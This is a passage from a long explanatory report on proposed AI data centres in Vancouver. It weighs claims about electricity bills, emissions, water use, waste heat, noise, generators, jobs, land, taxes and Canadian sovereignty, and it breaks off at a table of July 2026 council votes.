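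The Vancouver projects could raise bills, but probably not by much on their own. The worry about bills makes more sense as an objection to a policy of connecting many such projects, especially if some of them avoid paying the premium.

BC Hydro has spoken about bills only in general terms. The call's stated aims include "protecting rate stability for existing BC Hydro customers", and BC Hydro's chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, said in January that the process would protect long-term affordability. Neither BC Hydro nor the British Columbia Utilities Commission, which approves its rates, appears to have published an estimate of how the Vancouver projects would affect bills. Outsiders cannot calculate one properly without the terms of Telus's agreement.

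### The 7.1% rise in the United States

Solomon Yi-Kieran of COPE pointed to the United States as a warning. Fishman supports this with figures credited to Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation: residential electricity bills rose 7.1% in 2025, and by up to 20% in some states, and AI data centres were a significant cause.

The 7.1% figure is the rise in bills from all causes, not just data centres, across a country where some states have many data centres and others have few. Fuel prices, storm repairs, new power lines and general inflation all affect what households pay. Bills also depend on how much electricity households use, so a cold winter can raise them even if the price stays the same. A "significant" cause could account for a tenth of the rise or most of it, and the figure doesn't show how much came from data centres.

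The number also doesn't carry over to British Columbia because much of the United States prices electricity differently. In many states, utilities buy power in wholesale markets, where the last and most expensive plant needed sets the price that all the plants receive. Some of those markets also hold auctions to secure enough capacity for future years. When data centres push up expected demand, the price can rise quickly and by a large amount for all the electricity sold, including power from plants that cost no more to run than before.

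BC Hydro is publicly owned and generates most of its power itself. A new data centre does not make power from BC Hydro's old dams more expensive, so customers share only the extra cost of the additional supply. Rates should therefore rise more slowly and by less than in an American market where supply is tight. They could still rise, because cheap hydroelectricity is limited and a drought can force BC Hydro to buy power from its neighbours at market prices.

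Neighbouring Alberta is closer to the American model, with a competitive wholesale market. Meta plans a very large AI data centre north of Edmonton. Premier Danielle Smith insists that the centre will not raise electricity prices but advises worried customers to "lock in a price" before it connects (MacPherson, 2026, *Smith Tells Albertans to ‘Lock In’ Power Prices*). Her advice would make little sense in most of British Columbia, where households buy from BC Hydro at regulated rates.

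### Greenhouse gas emissions

Telus said 98% of the power would be renewable. If so, emissions from running the data centres would be low by the usual method, which assumes every customer uses the utility's average mix of power. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied the other 2%, M3 would account for about 1,800 tonnes a year at full load, and the 150 MW cluster for about 10,500.

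But the average mix does not show which power stations would run more because of the data centre. If gas plants supplied all of M3's electricity, emissions would be about 91,000 tonnes a year, 50 times the figure based on the average mix. The true figure probably lies between the two and changes from year to year. In a wet year, BC Hydro may have water to spare, so the data centre would mainly reduce its exports of clean power to places that burn gas or coal. In a dry year, it may import more, which is the basis of Lowan's complaint about coal-fired electricity from the United States.

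BC Hydro also still uses gas plants in British Columbia. In August 2026 it agreed to buy Island Generation, an existing 275 MW gas plant on Vancouver Island (Swagath, 2026, *BC Hydro to buy Island Generation facility in British Columbia*). That is nearly twice the planned size of the Telus cluster. Waters (2026), in *BC Hydro just bought a gas power plant*, contrasts the purchase with the province's commitment to generate only clean energy by 2030. The purchase does not add emissions by itself, and nothing connects it to the Vancouver data centres. The plant's emissions depend on how often BC Hydro runs it, and every large new customer makes it a little harder to leave the plant switched off.

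Telus's claim about renewable power has become harder to check. BC Hydro used to report its performance against the clean electricity standard in its annual report, but Waters found that in 2026 it dropped the subject there and left the figures to its separate sustainability report.

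## Water, heat and noise

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so its cooling runs day and night. The cooling method largely determines how much water the building needs and how much noise the neighbours hear.

### Two ways to cool a data centre

Data centres have traditionally cooled their air by evaporating water, as Mohammad Shahrad, who teaches computer engineering at the University of British Columbia, explained to Vancity Lookout. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes about 1.5 litres of water. The vapour escapes outdoors, so the operator has to keep adding water, usually from the city's supply.

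A closed-loop system reuses the same liquid. Cold liquid flows through pipes behind the servers or beside the chips, absorbs heat, releases it elsewhere and returns. Very little of the liquid escapes.

A data centre can have a closed cooling loop inside and still use a lot of water, depending on how heat leaves the loop. The heat can warm other buildings, or fans can blow outdoor air over the pipes, often with help from refrigeration machines called chillers. But an operator can also cool the loop with a tower on the roof that evaporates water.

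Telus told Phan Nay that its closed-loop system would absorb heat without letting water evaporate and would cut the energy used for cooling by 80%. In its reply to the May march, Telus instead called the data centre "80% more energy-efficient" than a traditional one, which is a much bigger claim. If cooling takes 30% of a traditional data centre's electricity, cutting that by 80% saves 24% of the total.

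Westbank's application for M3, the Mount Pleasant building, was much vaguer. The City of Vancouver planners' report mentions new mechanical equipment behind screens on the roof, but does not specify a cooling system or a volume of water. Westbank would have to describe its "cooling concept" later, in a study of waste heat. It had said on the city's web page that it would minimise noise and water use. Someone who works next door asked, "But what does that mean?" in a letter of objection published by the city.

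The planners responded to the public's worries about water with one sentence, saying that Vancouver's building by-law sets requirements for recirculating cooling water. Those requirements should prevent an operator from running tap water through the building once and sending it down the drain. They might not prevent evaporative cooling, because a cooling tower also recirculates its water while losing some to the air.

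### Where the 70,000 litres came from

The Vancouver petition's figure of 55,000 to 70,000 litres a day also appeared in the left-wing Spring Magazine, which applied it to "one centre" without giving a source.

The number almost certainly came from Nanaimo, a city on Vancouver Island. On 6 November 2025, six months before Telus's announcement, the city responded to public concern about a data centre at 2090 East Wellington Road. Its *City statement on the proposed data centre and water usage* (2025) put the centre's water use at 55,000 to 69,000 litres a day at full size. Two days later, a petitioner named Ian rounded this to "55,000-70,000 litres" in *Stop Nanaimo City from building AI data centres*. Nanaimo councillor Ben Geselbracht also rounded the top of the range to 70,000, according to The Discourse's *What’s the deal with the proposed data centre in Nanaimo?*. The Vancouver campaign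 then used the same rounded range.

Nanaimo officials told The Discourse that their data centre would store data and not be for AI. The figure therefore came from a data centre in another city with a different purpose.

A better estimate for Vancouver comes from Telus's promise to save 90% of the water, or about 300 million litres a year at full scale. The remaining 10% would be about 33 million litres a year, or 91,000 litres a day for the two buildings together. Splitting that in proportion to their planned power gives about 19,000 litres a day for M3 and 72,000 for the downtown building. The opponents' range is too high for M3 and only coincidentally about right for the downtown building.

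| Estimate | Litres a day |
| --- | --- |
| Torin LaRocque's estimate in May, both sites | 1,400 |
| M3, from Telus's figures | 19,000 |
| Nanaimo data centre | 55,000 to 69,000 |
| Both Vancouver sites, from Telus's figures | 91,000 |
| Both Vancouver sites, if evaporation removed all the heat | 4.5 million |

Daily Hive published a water-use figure from LaRocque, the protest's founder, that assumed each of 60,000 GPUs would answer one prompt a day. A busy GPU answers far more, so LaRocque was claiming much less water use than the company's figures imply.

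The last row assumes that both buildings run at full power and use 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the figure given above. Water use depends heavily on the cooling design. The leaflet that warned of "millions of litres a day" would have been right about a fully evaporative system, but Telus did not propose one.

Nobody outside the companies has been able to check the 91,000-litre figure. Telus did not say what the remaining water was for. Some would go to washrooms and to topping up the loop, but if the operator also used evaporation on hot days, most of the demand could fall in summer. Full evaporative cooling at both sites would use 33 million litres in about a week, so a modest yearly total could include some days of very high use. Telus also planned to use recycled water from BC Place, which would reduce demand for drinking water by an unknown amount.

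Some evidence from existing data centres favours Telus. In response to a freedom of information request, the City of Vancouver (2025) released two years of water readings for two of them, one a few blocks from M3. The city bills in units of 100 cubic feet, about 2,830 litres. On that basis, neither building averaged more than about 740 litres a day in any billing period with a working meter. The one that used more water used two to three times as much in summer as in winter. The readings show that a data centre in Vancouver can run on very little water, though these two may use far less power than M3 would.

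### The comparison with households

Canadians each use very roughly 220 litres of water a day at home. At that rate, the two data centres' 91,000 litres a day would supply about 410 people, and M3's share about 85. Metro Vancouver delivers around a billion litres a day, so the data centres would add about 0.01% to demand.

Nanaimo's comparison made its data centre's water use look smaller than it is. The city equated 69,000 litres with the needs of 60 people, or a 35-unit apartment building. It assumed 1,135 litres per person, the amount engineers allow for on the busiest day of the year when they size pipes. At ordinary household consumption, 69,000 litres would supply about 310 people. Other comparisons in the same statement are more useful. A shopping mall in Nanaimo uses about 100,000 litres a day, and a car wash uses about 44,000.

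The volume of water explains little of the anger in Vancouver. When Telus announced the projects, the region was already under Stage 2 water restrictions, which banned lawn watering, and Spring Magazine reported a move to Stage 3 before the June march. These rules limit outdoor uses such as watering gardens but would not have limited cooling water inside a data centre. Residents could find that unfair whether the volume was 19,000 litres a day or 90,000.

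The objection is weak as a claim about the water supply, though, if the operator keeps Telus's promises. It is much stronger if the operator chooses evaporative cooling, because 4.5 million litres a day would be nearly half a percent of the region's supply, with demand highest in the driest months.

The planners found that M3 would not need a bigger water main. They relied on an engineering firm's calculation for domestic use and firefighting, made in January 2025, eight months before Westbank applied for the rezoning. The calculation is evidence that the pipes are large enough, but it does not limit how much water the operator could use over a year.

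When Nanaimo staff issued the development permit in February 2026, they limited water use through a covenant on the property's title. The covenant caps average flow over any 12 months at 0.8 litres per second, or about 69,000 litres a day, according to the radio station 102.3 The Wave. The planners' conditions for M3 contain no such cap.

### Using the waste heat

M3 would connect to the False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility, a city-owned network that pipes hot water to 47 buildings. A plant under the Cambie Bridge extracts most of the network's heat from sewage, and gas boilers help in cold weather. Liquid leaving a data centre is usually too cool to heat homes directly, so the operator or the utility would probably need heat pumps to raise its temperature.

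Shahrad called this one of the best ways to reuse a data centre's heat, and Vancouver already has the underground pipes, which most places do not. But M3 would produce far more heat than the network uses. At a full load of 26 MW, it would give off about 228,000 megawatt-hours a year. The utility supplied 63,000 megawatt-hours of heat in 2025, according to Phan Nay, and 41,000 of those came from sewage. The remaining 22,000 is about a tenth of M3's heat output.

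Heat from M3 could be very useful on a cold January evening, when the utility relies on its gas boilers. In July, when the network needs little heat beyond hot water for taps and showers, M3 would have to release most of its heat outdoors. The city expects the data centre to help the network expand, which would let it use a larger share of the heat.

About 30% of the utility's energy is not renewable. If heat from M3 replaced all of that, it would avoid very roughly 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting emissions from the electricity used by heat pumps. That is about twice the emissions from M3's own electricity if it comes from BC Hydro's average mix, but a small fraction of them if it comes from gas plants.

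Telus's claim about "the equivalent of 150,000 homes" needs more caution. At full load, the two Vancouver buildings would give off about 1.1 million megawatt-hours of heat a year, or 7.4 megawatt-hours per home, which is a plausible amount for an apartment. The claim therefore holds only if the networks use almost all of that heat, all year round. Even then, the heat would fall short in winter, because 126 MW divided among 150,000 homes is 840 watts each, less than a small plug-in heater provides. The figure reflects the buildings' annual heat output and does not show how many homes they would keep warm.

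### Whether anyone had to deliver the heat

For M3, the planners made heat recovery a "material condition" of approval. The owner would have to show the city a workable plan, then pay for the equipment, have it running before anyone occupied the building, and keep supplying heat for as long as the building remained a data centre. The owner could not recover the cost through the utility's rates.

This is the strongest environmental condition in the planners' report, and it did not originate with the protests. *M3 Main Alley*, a brochure for prospective tenants, already told them that the city's support depended on joining the heating network. (The brochure offered at most 16 MW of electricity, well below the 26 MW Telus later announced.)

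However, the condition sets no minimum amount of heat that must go to the network. The cooling system must give priority to the network "when the NEU network is able to accept such waste heat", and the owner can release the rest. M3 could therefore comply while sending most of its heat into the air. The condition is only a recommendation until council approves the rezoning, and council put off that decision in July.

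The downtown site has no equivalent set of conditions for the ten-storey building, because Westbank had not applied for it by late July. Telus said the building would supply heat to Creative Energy's downtown steam network, but the heat from a data centre is much too cool to make steam. It could warm the water going into the boilers, or heat pumps could supply a separate hot-water network. Creative Energy did not answer Phan Nay's questions about the plan.

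Telus's departure in November weakened this promise less than the other environmental promises. A rezoning condition would apply to Westbank regardless of its partner, but the water-savings figures came from Telus, and the new partner had not publicly adopted them.

### Heat in the neighbourhood

Some residents feared that M3 would make Mount Pleasant hotter. One wrote to council that data centres create "heat islands" reaching up to 10 kilometres, and recalled the deadly heat wave of 2021. She also pointed out that the heating network would take most of the waste heat in the colder months.

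A building this size is very unlikely to have an effect over 10 kilometres. Its 26 MW of heat, spread over a circle of that radius, would add less than 0.1 watts per square metre, while midday summer sun delivers around 900. But M3's heat output would be about ten times the midday sunshine falling on its own lot, and it would continue all night. Whether a neighbour with open windows noticed would depend on the position of the fans and the wind direction. The planners did not report any modelling of this.

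### Backup generators

Data centres normally keep diesel generators for power cuts. The planners' report on M3 does not mention any, so their number, position and exhaust are unknown. Backing up the whole 26 MW would take about ten large generators, which together would burn roughly 7,000 litres of diesel an hour. An operator might back up much less, since it can pause and restart some AI work.

Another proposal in East Vancouver shows what the equipment might look like. It would put cooling machinery and diesel generators on the roof, behind screens and on mounts that absorb vibration, according to Daily Hive's *'Sovereign' data centre development proposed*.

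Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart, and long exposure can cause cancer. Exposure from emergency generators is usually brief. The City of Vancouver's *Noise Control By-law* (2025) exempts a generator test from the usual noise limits if it takes place in the daytime, no more than once a month, and lasts up to an hour. It also allows one three-hour test a year, for a total of 15 hours a year at up to 80 decibels. The exemption is for "an emergency generator", so ten generators tested separately could apparently make noise for 150 hours a year.

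One letter to council cited American operators that run gas generators for extra power, but BC Hydro would supply the Vancouver buildings with power. Generator testing poses a smaller risk that deserves a proper estimate, particularly with homes nearby, and councillor Lucy Maloney requested one in her July motion.

### What the noise by-law measures

Most of the constant noise from a data centre comes from fans and chillers. Telus told Vancity Lookout that it was designing both buildings with soundproofing and would comply with the city's by-law. A supporter wrote to the City of Vancouver that modern data centres are "silent to the outside world", while an opponent called them far worse than any plane or car. Neither offered measurements from a comparable building.

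The by-law treats any sound that lasts more than three minutes as continuous. Its limits depend on the time of day and on the noise zones of both the source and the listener. The planners proposed to put M3 in the "intermediate" zone, which would set these limits:

| Where the neighbour is | Daytime limit | Night limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet zone | 60 dBA | 50 dBA |
| Intermediate, activity or event zone | 70 dBA | 65 dBA |

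The by-law's night hours run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or to 10 a.m. on Sundays and holidays. Vancity Lookout compares 45 dBA to a modern dishwasher and 65 to 70 dBA to a vacuum cleaner. A data centre could therefore sound about as loud as a vacuum cleaner all night to a neighbour in an intermediate zone without breaking the by-law. The by-law protects homes in quiet zones much better.

Inspectors normally measure the sound in the street or lane beside the neighbour's property. The by-law requires the meter to be at least 1.2 metres above the ground, so they may measure well below a bedroom that faces rooftop fans.

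Low-frequency noise is harder to regulate. The "A" in dBA means the meter gives less weight to deep sounds, because human ears are less sensitive to them. For a deep hum at 63 hertz, the meter subtracts about 26 decibels, so a 75-decibel hum would register as 49 dBA, just within the strictest night limit for M3. But deep sounds pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones, so the hum may be the noise people notice in bed.

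Another scale, dBC, gives low frequencies nearly full weight. Vancouver uses it to limit bass from music and amplified sound in commercial premises, normally to 65 dBC at night, but not to limit noise from fans or chillers. When residents raised noise, the planners replied that the by-law regulates it on industrial sites. That is true, but the dBC limit does not apply to a data centre's hum.

Complaints from elsewhere suggest that data centre noise is a real problem, though they don't show what M3 would sound like. The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026) describes people living near data centres who say a constant low vibration has harmed their health. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, warned about repetitive fan noise because both Vancouver sites are close to homes.

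A closer comparison is an eight-storey data centre in downtown Chicago, run by Digital Realty. It could draw up to 10 MW, less than half of M3's planned load. Neighbours said the rooftop fans kept them awake, and inspectors found illegal noise levels in 2019, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The city later fined the company over its diesel generators. Downtown noise did not mask the fans in Chicago. Shahrad thought the background noise of a city might still make the Vancouver buildings less noticeable, but said, "We just don't know."

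Engineers can assess a building's noise before construction. For another Telus building in Vancouver, at 2212 West 10th Avenue, BKL Consultants measured the existing noise and predicted how much the new rooftop equipment and generator would add at neighbouring properties. It then compared the result with the by-law and suggested ways to reduce the noise. The planners' report on M3 cites no such study and does not require one before the rezoning.

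### The converted building at 175 West Cordova

Vancouver already has a converted data centre that could provide local evidence, at 175 West Cordova Street on the edge of downtown. Maloney's motion cited it as an AI data centre conversion that was already moving forward.

The City of Vancouver's *175 W Cordova St (DP-2022-00689) development application* shows that the Director of Planning issued a permit on 26 July 2023 for new air-cooled chillers, replacement exhaust fans and transformers, and the relocation of a load bank, which draws power so that operators can test generators. M3's neighbours were worried about this kind of equipment, and the permit did not need a council vote.

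Late in the afternoon of 24 October 2025, when the higher daytime limit applied, a city inspector measured the noise from the building near 128 West Cordova. The City of Vancouver (2025) released the inspector's report in November after someone requested it. The inspector recorded the sound as continuous and noted pedestrians and traffic in the background. One reading at that hour cannot show what residents hear at night, or whether the new equipment made the street louder.

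Maloney wanted staff to compare complaints from before and after the conversion, measure current noise levels and check whether the by-law adequately covers low-frequency sound. That would provide much better evidence than Telus's assurances or stories from Chicago. The results would still need careful interpretation, because the two buildings may differ in power, fans and distance from the nearest homes.

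## Jobs, industrial land and Canadian control of computing

Supporters said the data centres would bring Vancouver skilled jobs and investment, and give Canadians computing power that no foreign government could cut off. Opponents replied that data centres employ few people, take up land that other businesses need, and pay the city very little.

### The jobs Telus promised

Telus forecast more than 1,000 construction jobs and "hundreds" of operating jobs. BetaKit put the number of permanent jobs at 525. Both forecasts cover all three sites, including Kamloops, and Telus did not say how many of the jobs would be in Vancouver.

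The planners' report on M3, the Mount Pleasant building, has no job estimate either. Residents had complained that the project offered "minimal employment and poor economic benefit", as the City of Vancouver's summary put it. The planners replied to most of the other complaints on their list but not that one.

Telus's forecast of $9 billion in economic value is even harder to assess. The company's chief executive, Darren Entwistle, described the sum as going into the Canadian economy, but elsewhere in the same news release Telus assigned it to British Columbia. Telus did not explain how it calculated the figure or how many years it covers.

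### What auditors found in Virginia

In her July motion, Councillor Lucy Maloney warned that data centres could occupy scarce land while creating fewer lasting jobs than other uses. She cited *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which investigates public policy for Virginia's legislature. Virginia has the world's largest data centre market.

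JLARC's staff held more than 250 interviews with companies, officials, residents and experts. They also analysed the spending and employment figures that companies report when they claim a state tax exemption. Researchers at the University of Virginia entered the spending figures into an economic model called IMPLAN, which estimates the jobs this spending supports at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. The model leaves out some costs, such as the health effects of the extra carbon emissions.

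In the model, the industry contributed 74,000 jobs a year, 59,000 from construction and 15,000 from running the data centres. Most of the people in these jobs do not work in a data centre. JLARC estimated that a little over 8,000 people, including contractors, did so full-time in the 2023 financial year.

Company representatives told JLARC that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centres. The jobs pay about US$100,000 a year on average. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak.

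Both sides can find support in these numbers. George Mason University (2026), in a briefing on the study, calls it misleading to say either that data centres create tens of thousands of permanent jobs or that they create almost none.

### Applying the figures to Vancouver

JLARC's ratio of workers to floor area gives a rough check on Telus's 525 permanent jobs.

| Site | Floor area (square feet) | Permanent jobs at JLARC's ratio |
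| --- | --- | --- |
| Kamloops | 215,000 | 43 |
| Mount Pleasant | 100,000 | 20 |
| Downtown Vancouver | 400,000 | 80 |
| All three | 715,000 | 143 |

Telus promised more than three times as many jobs. Its figure could still be right, because AI data centres pack more equipment into each room than the older buildings in Virginia, and that equipment needs maintenance. Telus may also have counted software and sales staff.

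Estimates of how many people Telus's three sites would employ depend heavily on whether they are based on floor space or power. The Government of Saskatchewan expects at least 80 operating jobs at Bell's data centre outside Regina, which has 90,000 square feet of floor space and is planned for 300 MW. Telus's sites would employ about 640 people at the same number of jobs per square foot, but only 40 at the same number per megawatt.

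All of these estimates give M3 a small workforce except the one based on Bell's floor area, which gives about 90. Even if Telus's total is right, M3's share would be about 75 jobs by floor area or 90 by power. A full office building of M3's size could hold very roughly 400 to 550 people, and a business as labour-intensive as JLARC's distribution centres would employ about 150.

The office comparison is a little unfair to Westbank, though, because offices provide jobs only if the developer can find tenants, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic. In the motion, Maloney asked for a better comparison, with "other viable industrial uses for the land".

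The construction figures apply less well to Vancouver. JLARC's figure of 1,500 workers is for constructing a new building, while M3 already has its walls and floors and would mainly need electrical and cooling work. Virginia also starts new data centres regularly, so its builders can move from one project to the next, whereas two projects in Vancouver would provide construction work for only a few years.

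Much of the investment would also leave the country, because Telus planned to fill its buildings with chips from Nvidia, an American company. In Virginia, computers and mechanical equipment accounted for 68% of the data centre industry's capital spending, and most of that money went to companies outside the state. Construction accounted for 20%. A large investment in Vancouver would therefore not produce an equal amount of income for its residents.

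### Why industrial land is scarce

Greater Vancouver has little room for more industrial land because the sea, the mountains and the US border hem it in, and the province protects much of the remaining flat land for farming. Housing developers can usually outbid a workshop or a warehouse, so without protection much of the existing industrial land would probably become homes. Businesses that repair cars, bake bread or store building materials would then have to move farther from their customers.

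The M3 site has that protection under both the regional growth strategy and the city's own development plan. When residents asked for housing there instead, the planners replied that city policy does not support it. Enoch, Longhurst and Pettigrew (2026) asked in *Vancouver Is Getting AI Data Centres. That's Not Good* whether housing and businesses would be better uses of the two sites. Businesses are the realistic alternative for M3. Housing is more plausible downtown, where Westbank itself had briefly planned homes and a hotel.

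The draft by-law would allow offices, manufacturing, shops and wholesalers in M3 alongside the data centre. Its definition of industrial uses includes laboratories, catering kitchens, repair shops, rehearsal studios and artists' studios. The city's plan for the area favours digital entertainment and information technology, and the planners describe a cluster of digital media, biomedical and high-tech employers there.

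The plan also allows a much larger building than the 8,300 square metres Westbank asked for. Its maximum floor space ratio of 5.0 permits about 13,800 square metres on this lot. A data centre would employ few people and leave much of that space unbuilt, but Westbank had already dropped its plan to add office floors, and nobody else had publicly proposed a larger building.

The city's rules do not measure this loss. They class data centres as industrial under "transportation and storage", along with warehouses. Converting M3 from offices to a data centre would therefore increase the amount of industrial space on paper, even if far fewer people worked there. The draft by-law would also reserve at least two-thirds of the permitted floor area for industrial uses, so the owner could not later turn the whole building back into offices.

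### Whether the data centres need to be in the city

Mayor Ken Sim gave speed as the reason to build on city land. He said in Telus's announcement that new AI applications would need "ultra-low latency that only urban infrastructure can deliver". Latency is the delay while data travels between a user and a computer.

For most uses, faster response times are a weak argument for a site in central Vancouver. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A round trip to Kamloops, over 350 kilometres of cable each way, would add about 3.5 thousandths of a second, which nobody using a chatbot would notice. JLARC found that training AI models does not require a nearby data centre. A few tasks, such as controlling machines in real time, might benefit from one.

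Chris Madan, who leads Telus's AI data centre business, cited Vancouver's tech workers, start-ups and undersea cable links to Asia as other reasons to build there, in a Canada's National Observer story republished by iNFOnews. The buildings could also supply the city's heating networks, which a remote site could not. Of these reasons, heat depends most on the exact location, and it favours the downtown site, which sits on top of a steam plant.

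### What the city would receive

Vancouver normally charges developers for new floor area. Development cost levies help pay for infrastructure such as parks and pipes, and community amenity contributions are payments or facilities that the city secures when it rezones land. For M3, the planners expected both to be $0 because Westbank was converting an existing building. If the project needed more floor area than Westbank requested, the standard charges would apply to the excess.

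The city received $295,425 from the downtown site as a condition of the 2023 zoning change. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives noted that this would not pay for one affordable home. It also called the payment the only binding public benefit from that decision, but this overlooks the public art agreement. At M3, the main benefit to the city would be the waste-heat equipment.

The planners did not estimate property tax revenue. A data centre could be worth more than a half-empty office building and so generate more tax, but how much more is unclear.

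Tax revenue is usually the best argument for hosting a data centre. In the 2023 financial year, the industry provided 31% of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, and 7% in neighbouring Prince William County. Local officials told JLARC that the money had helped lower taxes on homes and build schools. They also liked the industry's small workforces, which put less pressure on roads and schools.

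This argument applies poorly to Vancouver. Virginia's counties collect much of the money by taxing the computers, which companies replace about every five years. Cities in British Columbia generally tax land and buildings, but not servers. M3 could hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips without the city collecting any property tax on them.

Some other governments tax data centres. Alberta has a levy of up to 2% on the value of computing equipment in large data centres. In July 2026, Virginia began taxing their electricity at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, M3 would owe about US$2.5 million a year at full load. Maloney's motion asked staff to look for a local equivalent, such as a larger amenity contribution.

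### The argument for sovereign AI

Supporters argued for the projects mainly on national grounds. American companies own most of the computing power that Canadians use for AI, and supporters saw two risks in that.

One concern is that foreigners could gain access to Canadian data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities order companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Canada. Hospitals, governments and companies with trade secrets have the most to lose. Rahul Krishnan, who develops AI tools for health care at the University of Toronto, told Canada's National Observer that privacy rules make it difficult to move health data across borders. With enough computing power in Canada, researchers could train models on that data without sending it abroad.

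The other risk is losing access to the computers. Milind Kandlikar, a professor of public policy at the University of British Columbia, warned that a country whose economy depends on AI located abroad can lose some of its independence. A foreign government could restrict the service during a trade dispute, or a company could raise its prices. Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University in Ontario, called the United States a neighbour "that we can't trust anymore".

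Telus said its customers would be Canadian businesses, start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Its sold-out data centre in Quebec is good evidence of demand, though it does not show how many buyers handled sensitive data.

These are good reasons to build AI data centres somewhere in Canada, but they don't favour Mount Pleasant over an industrial area with fewer neighbours.

### Canadian owners and American chips

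Madan said the data centres would be under Canadian control at every layer, including the hardware. Under Canadian ownership, Canadian staff would decide who could enter the building and use the machines, and Canadian courts and regulators could enforce privacy law directly against the operator. An American order for data would also be harder to enforce against Telus than against Google or Microsoft, although Telus does business in the United States and might still face such demands.

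A Canadian company can own its chips without controlling their supply. Telus planned to use Nvidia's processors, networking equipment and software. The US government already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, and it could in principle restrict exports to Canada. Chips already in Vancouver would keep working for a while, but the operator would eventually need spare parts, software updates and new models. If it replaced its equipment every five years, as data centres in Virginia typically do, it would need American approval each time.

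Canadian ownership protects better against foreign access to data than against a long cut-off of technology. It would still give Canada time in a dispute, because a foreign government can block new chip shipments much more easily than it can switch off machines that a Canadian company owns and runs.

Haggart also asked who the customers would be. A Canadian-owned data centre could rent its chips to American companies, which might keep the profits and control the software. Haggart called such companies "maple-washed". Some Vancouver residents asked whom M3 would serve, and the planners replied that the city has no policy on businesses with "contentious clients".

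Emily Lowan and federal NDP leader Avi Lewis criticised Telus for using Google's cloud service. Telus's use of the service is a fair reason to ask the company for details, but it does not show that customers' data in the new buildings would have gone to Google.

The sovereignty argument weakened when Telus left in November, because it depended on who would run the computers. Westbank is Canadian, but it is a property developer. If its new partner were American, Canada would lose much of the promised control even though the chips would still be in the country.

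### What Ottawa offered

The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), runs the programme that Telus joined. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invites proposals from Canadian firms for projects over 100 MW. ISED judges them on energy, Indigenous participation, sovereignty, economic benefit, performance, readiness and cost.

M3 alone was much too small to qualify, and the downtown site, at up to 100 MW, would fall just short of the threshold. Together they would pass it, but Telus's remaining site in Kamloops would not.

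The programme's sovereignty test is fairly loose. Applicants state on ISED's application form whether a Canadian-controlled organisation will hold majority control and whether all the data will stay in Canada. They can answer "no", and explaining why is optional. They also state who will own the GPUs and who the tenants will be.

Ottawa's programme for a public supercomputer is stricter. According to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, decision-making authority over the supercomputer must remain in Canada. The law firm Torys (2026) says applicants must show Canadian ownership or legally enforceable control for the facility's whole life. Companies like Telus cannot apply directly, but they can join a university or non-profit group that does.

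The data centre programme's non-binding memoranda aim only to "explore mechanisms" for getting a project built. Torys noted in January that Ottawa had said little about how this would lead to actual support. Companies use the form to say what help they want and what they will do if they get no federal money.

### Whether taxpayers paid

Protesters at the first two marches worried about the effect on public finances. The Tyee went further, saying in its subheading for the article by Enoch and colleagues that Ottawa "is subsidizing" the Telus projects. This was wrong, or at least premature, because the Government of Canada had said a week earlier that it had not committed any money.

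Ottawa had not announced financing terms by late July, according to Phan Nay, and the memorandum was still unfinished when Telus withdrew in November. The public record therefore shows no federal money committed to the Vancouver projects.

The following facts do not show that Telus received a subsidy, but they make it easy to see why people thought it had. A federal minister had shared a stage with Telus's chief executive, and the press often called the projects "government-backed", as Nichols (2026) still did in November in *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*. Ottawa is also spending heavily on AI computing in general. Policy Options puts federal plans at $2 billion over five years and warns that relying on foreign-controlled data centres could mean Ottawa is "funding its own dependence".

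But opponents were right that public support was under discussion. The Logic reported in May that Ottawa was "in talks to back" the cluster. Galea and Castaldo describe two ways the latest federal budget proposes to support such projects. In an offtake agreement, the government promises to buy some of a data centre's computing capacity. With a backstop, it promises to cover certain debts if the project fails. A backstop might cost nothing for years and then cost a great deal, especially if the chips lost their value faster than expected. Kandlikar warned that AI data centres could become "stranded assets" in this way.

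Dellplain cites a national poll from July in which most Canadians opposed government help for building data centres.

### Kris Krüg and the case for bargaining

Kris Krüg, a photographer who heads the BC + AI Ecosystem Association, accepted most of the sovereignty argument. He told Phan Nay that he was not objecting to AI itself, but to governments endorsing the Telus projects without saying what the public would get in return.

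Krüg's point about bargaining does not depend on federal funding, which Ottawa had not provided. His reason was that AI is now a heavy industry that uses public water, electricity and land. He also said that consultation is just "theatre" if it cannot change or stop a project.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives suggested community benefit agreements, in which a developer signs a contract with local people before a project goes ahead. The contract can set targets for local hiring, wages and noise, and give residents a role in monitoring them. No such contract covered Telus's 525 jobs or its environmental promises.

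An agreement of this kind would have to bind the owner of the building as well as the operator. Otherwise, Telus could have abandoned it in November along with its other promises. The city also had far more bargaining power over M3 than over the larger downtown site, where data storage was already a permitted use. Ottawa could have made its support for both sites conditional, for example on reserving some of the computing power for Canadian universities and hospitals.

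## July 2026 at city hall

In July, Vancouver's council had to decide for the first time how to use its power over M3, the Mount Pleasant building. Over eight days it sent the rezoning to a public hearing, refused to ask staff for new rules on data centres, and then called off the hearing two days before it was due. The main votes below are from the City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026) and, for 15 July, its *Report to Council* (2026).

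| Date | Proposal | Mover and seconder | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 July | Discuss the M3 rezoning in committee the next day | Maloney, Bligh | Lost, seven opposed |
| 14 July | Send the M3 rezoning to a public hearing | Dominato, Klassen | Carried, two opposed |
| 15 July | Work towards a technology hub | Klassen, Kirby-Yung | Carried, two opposed |
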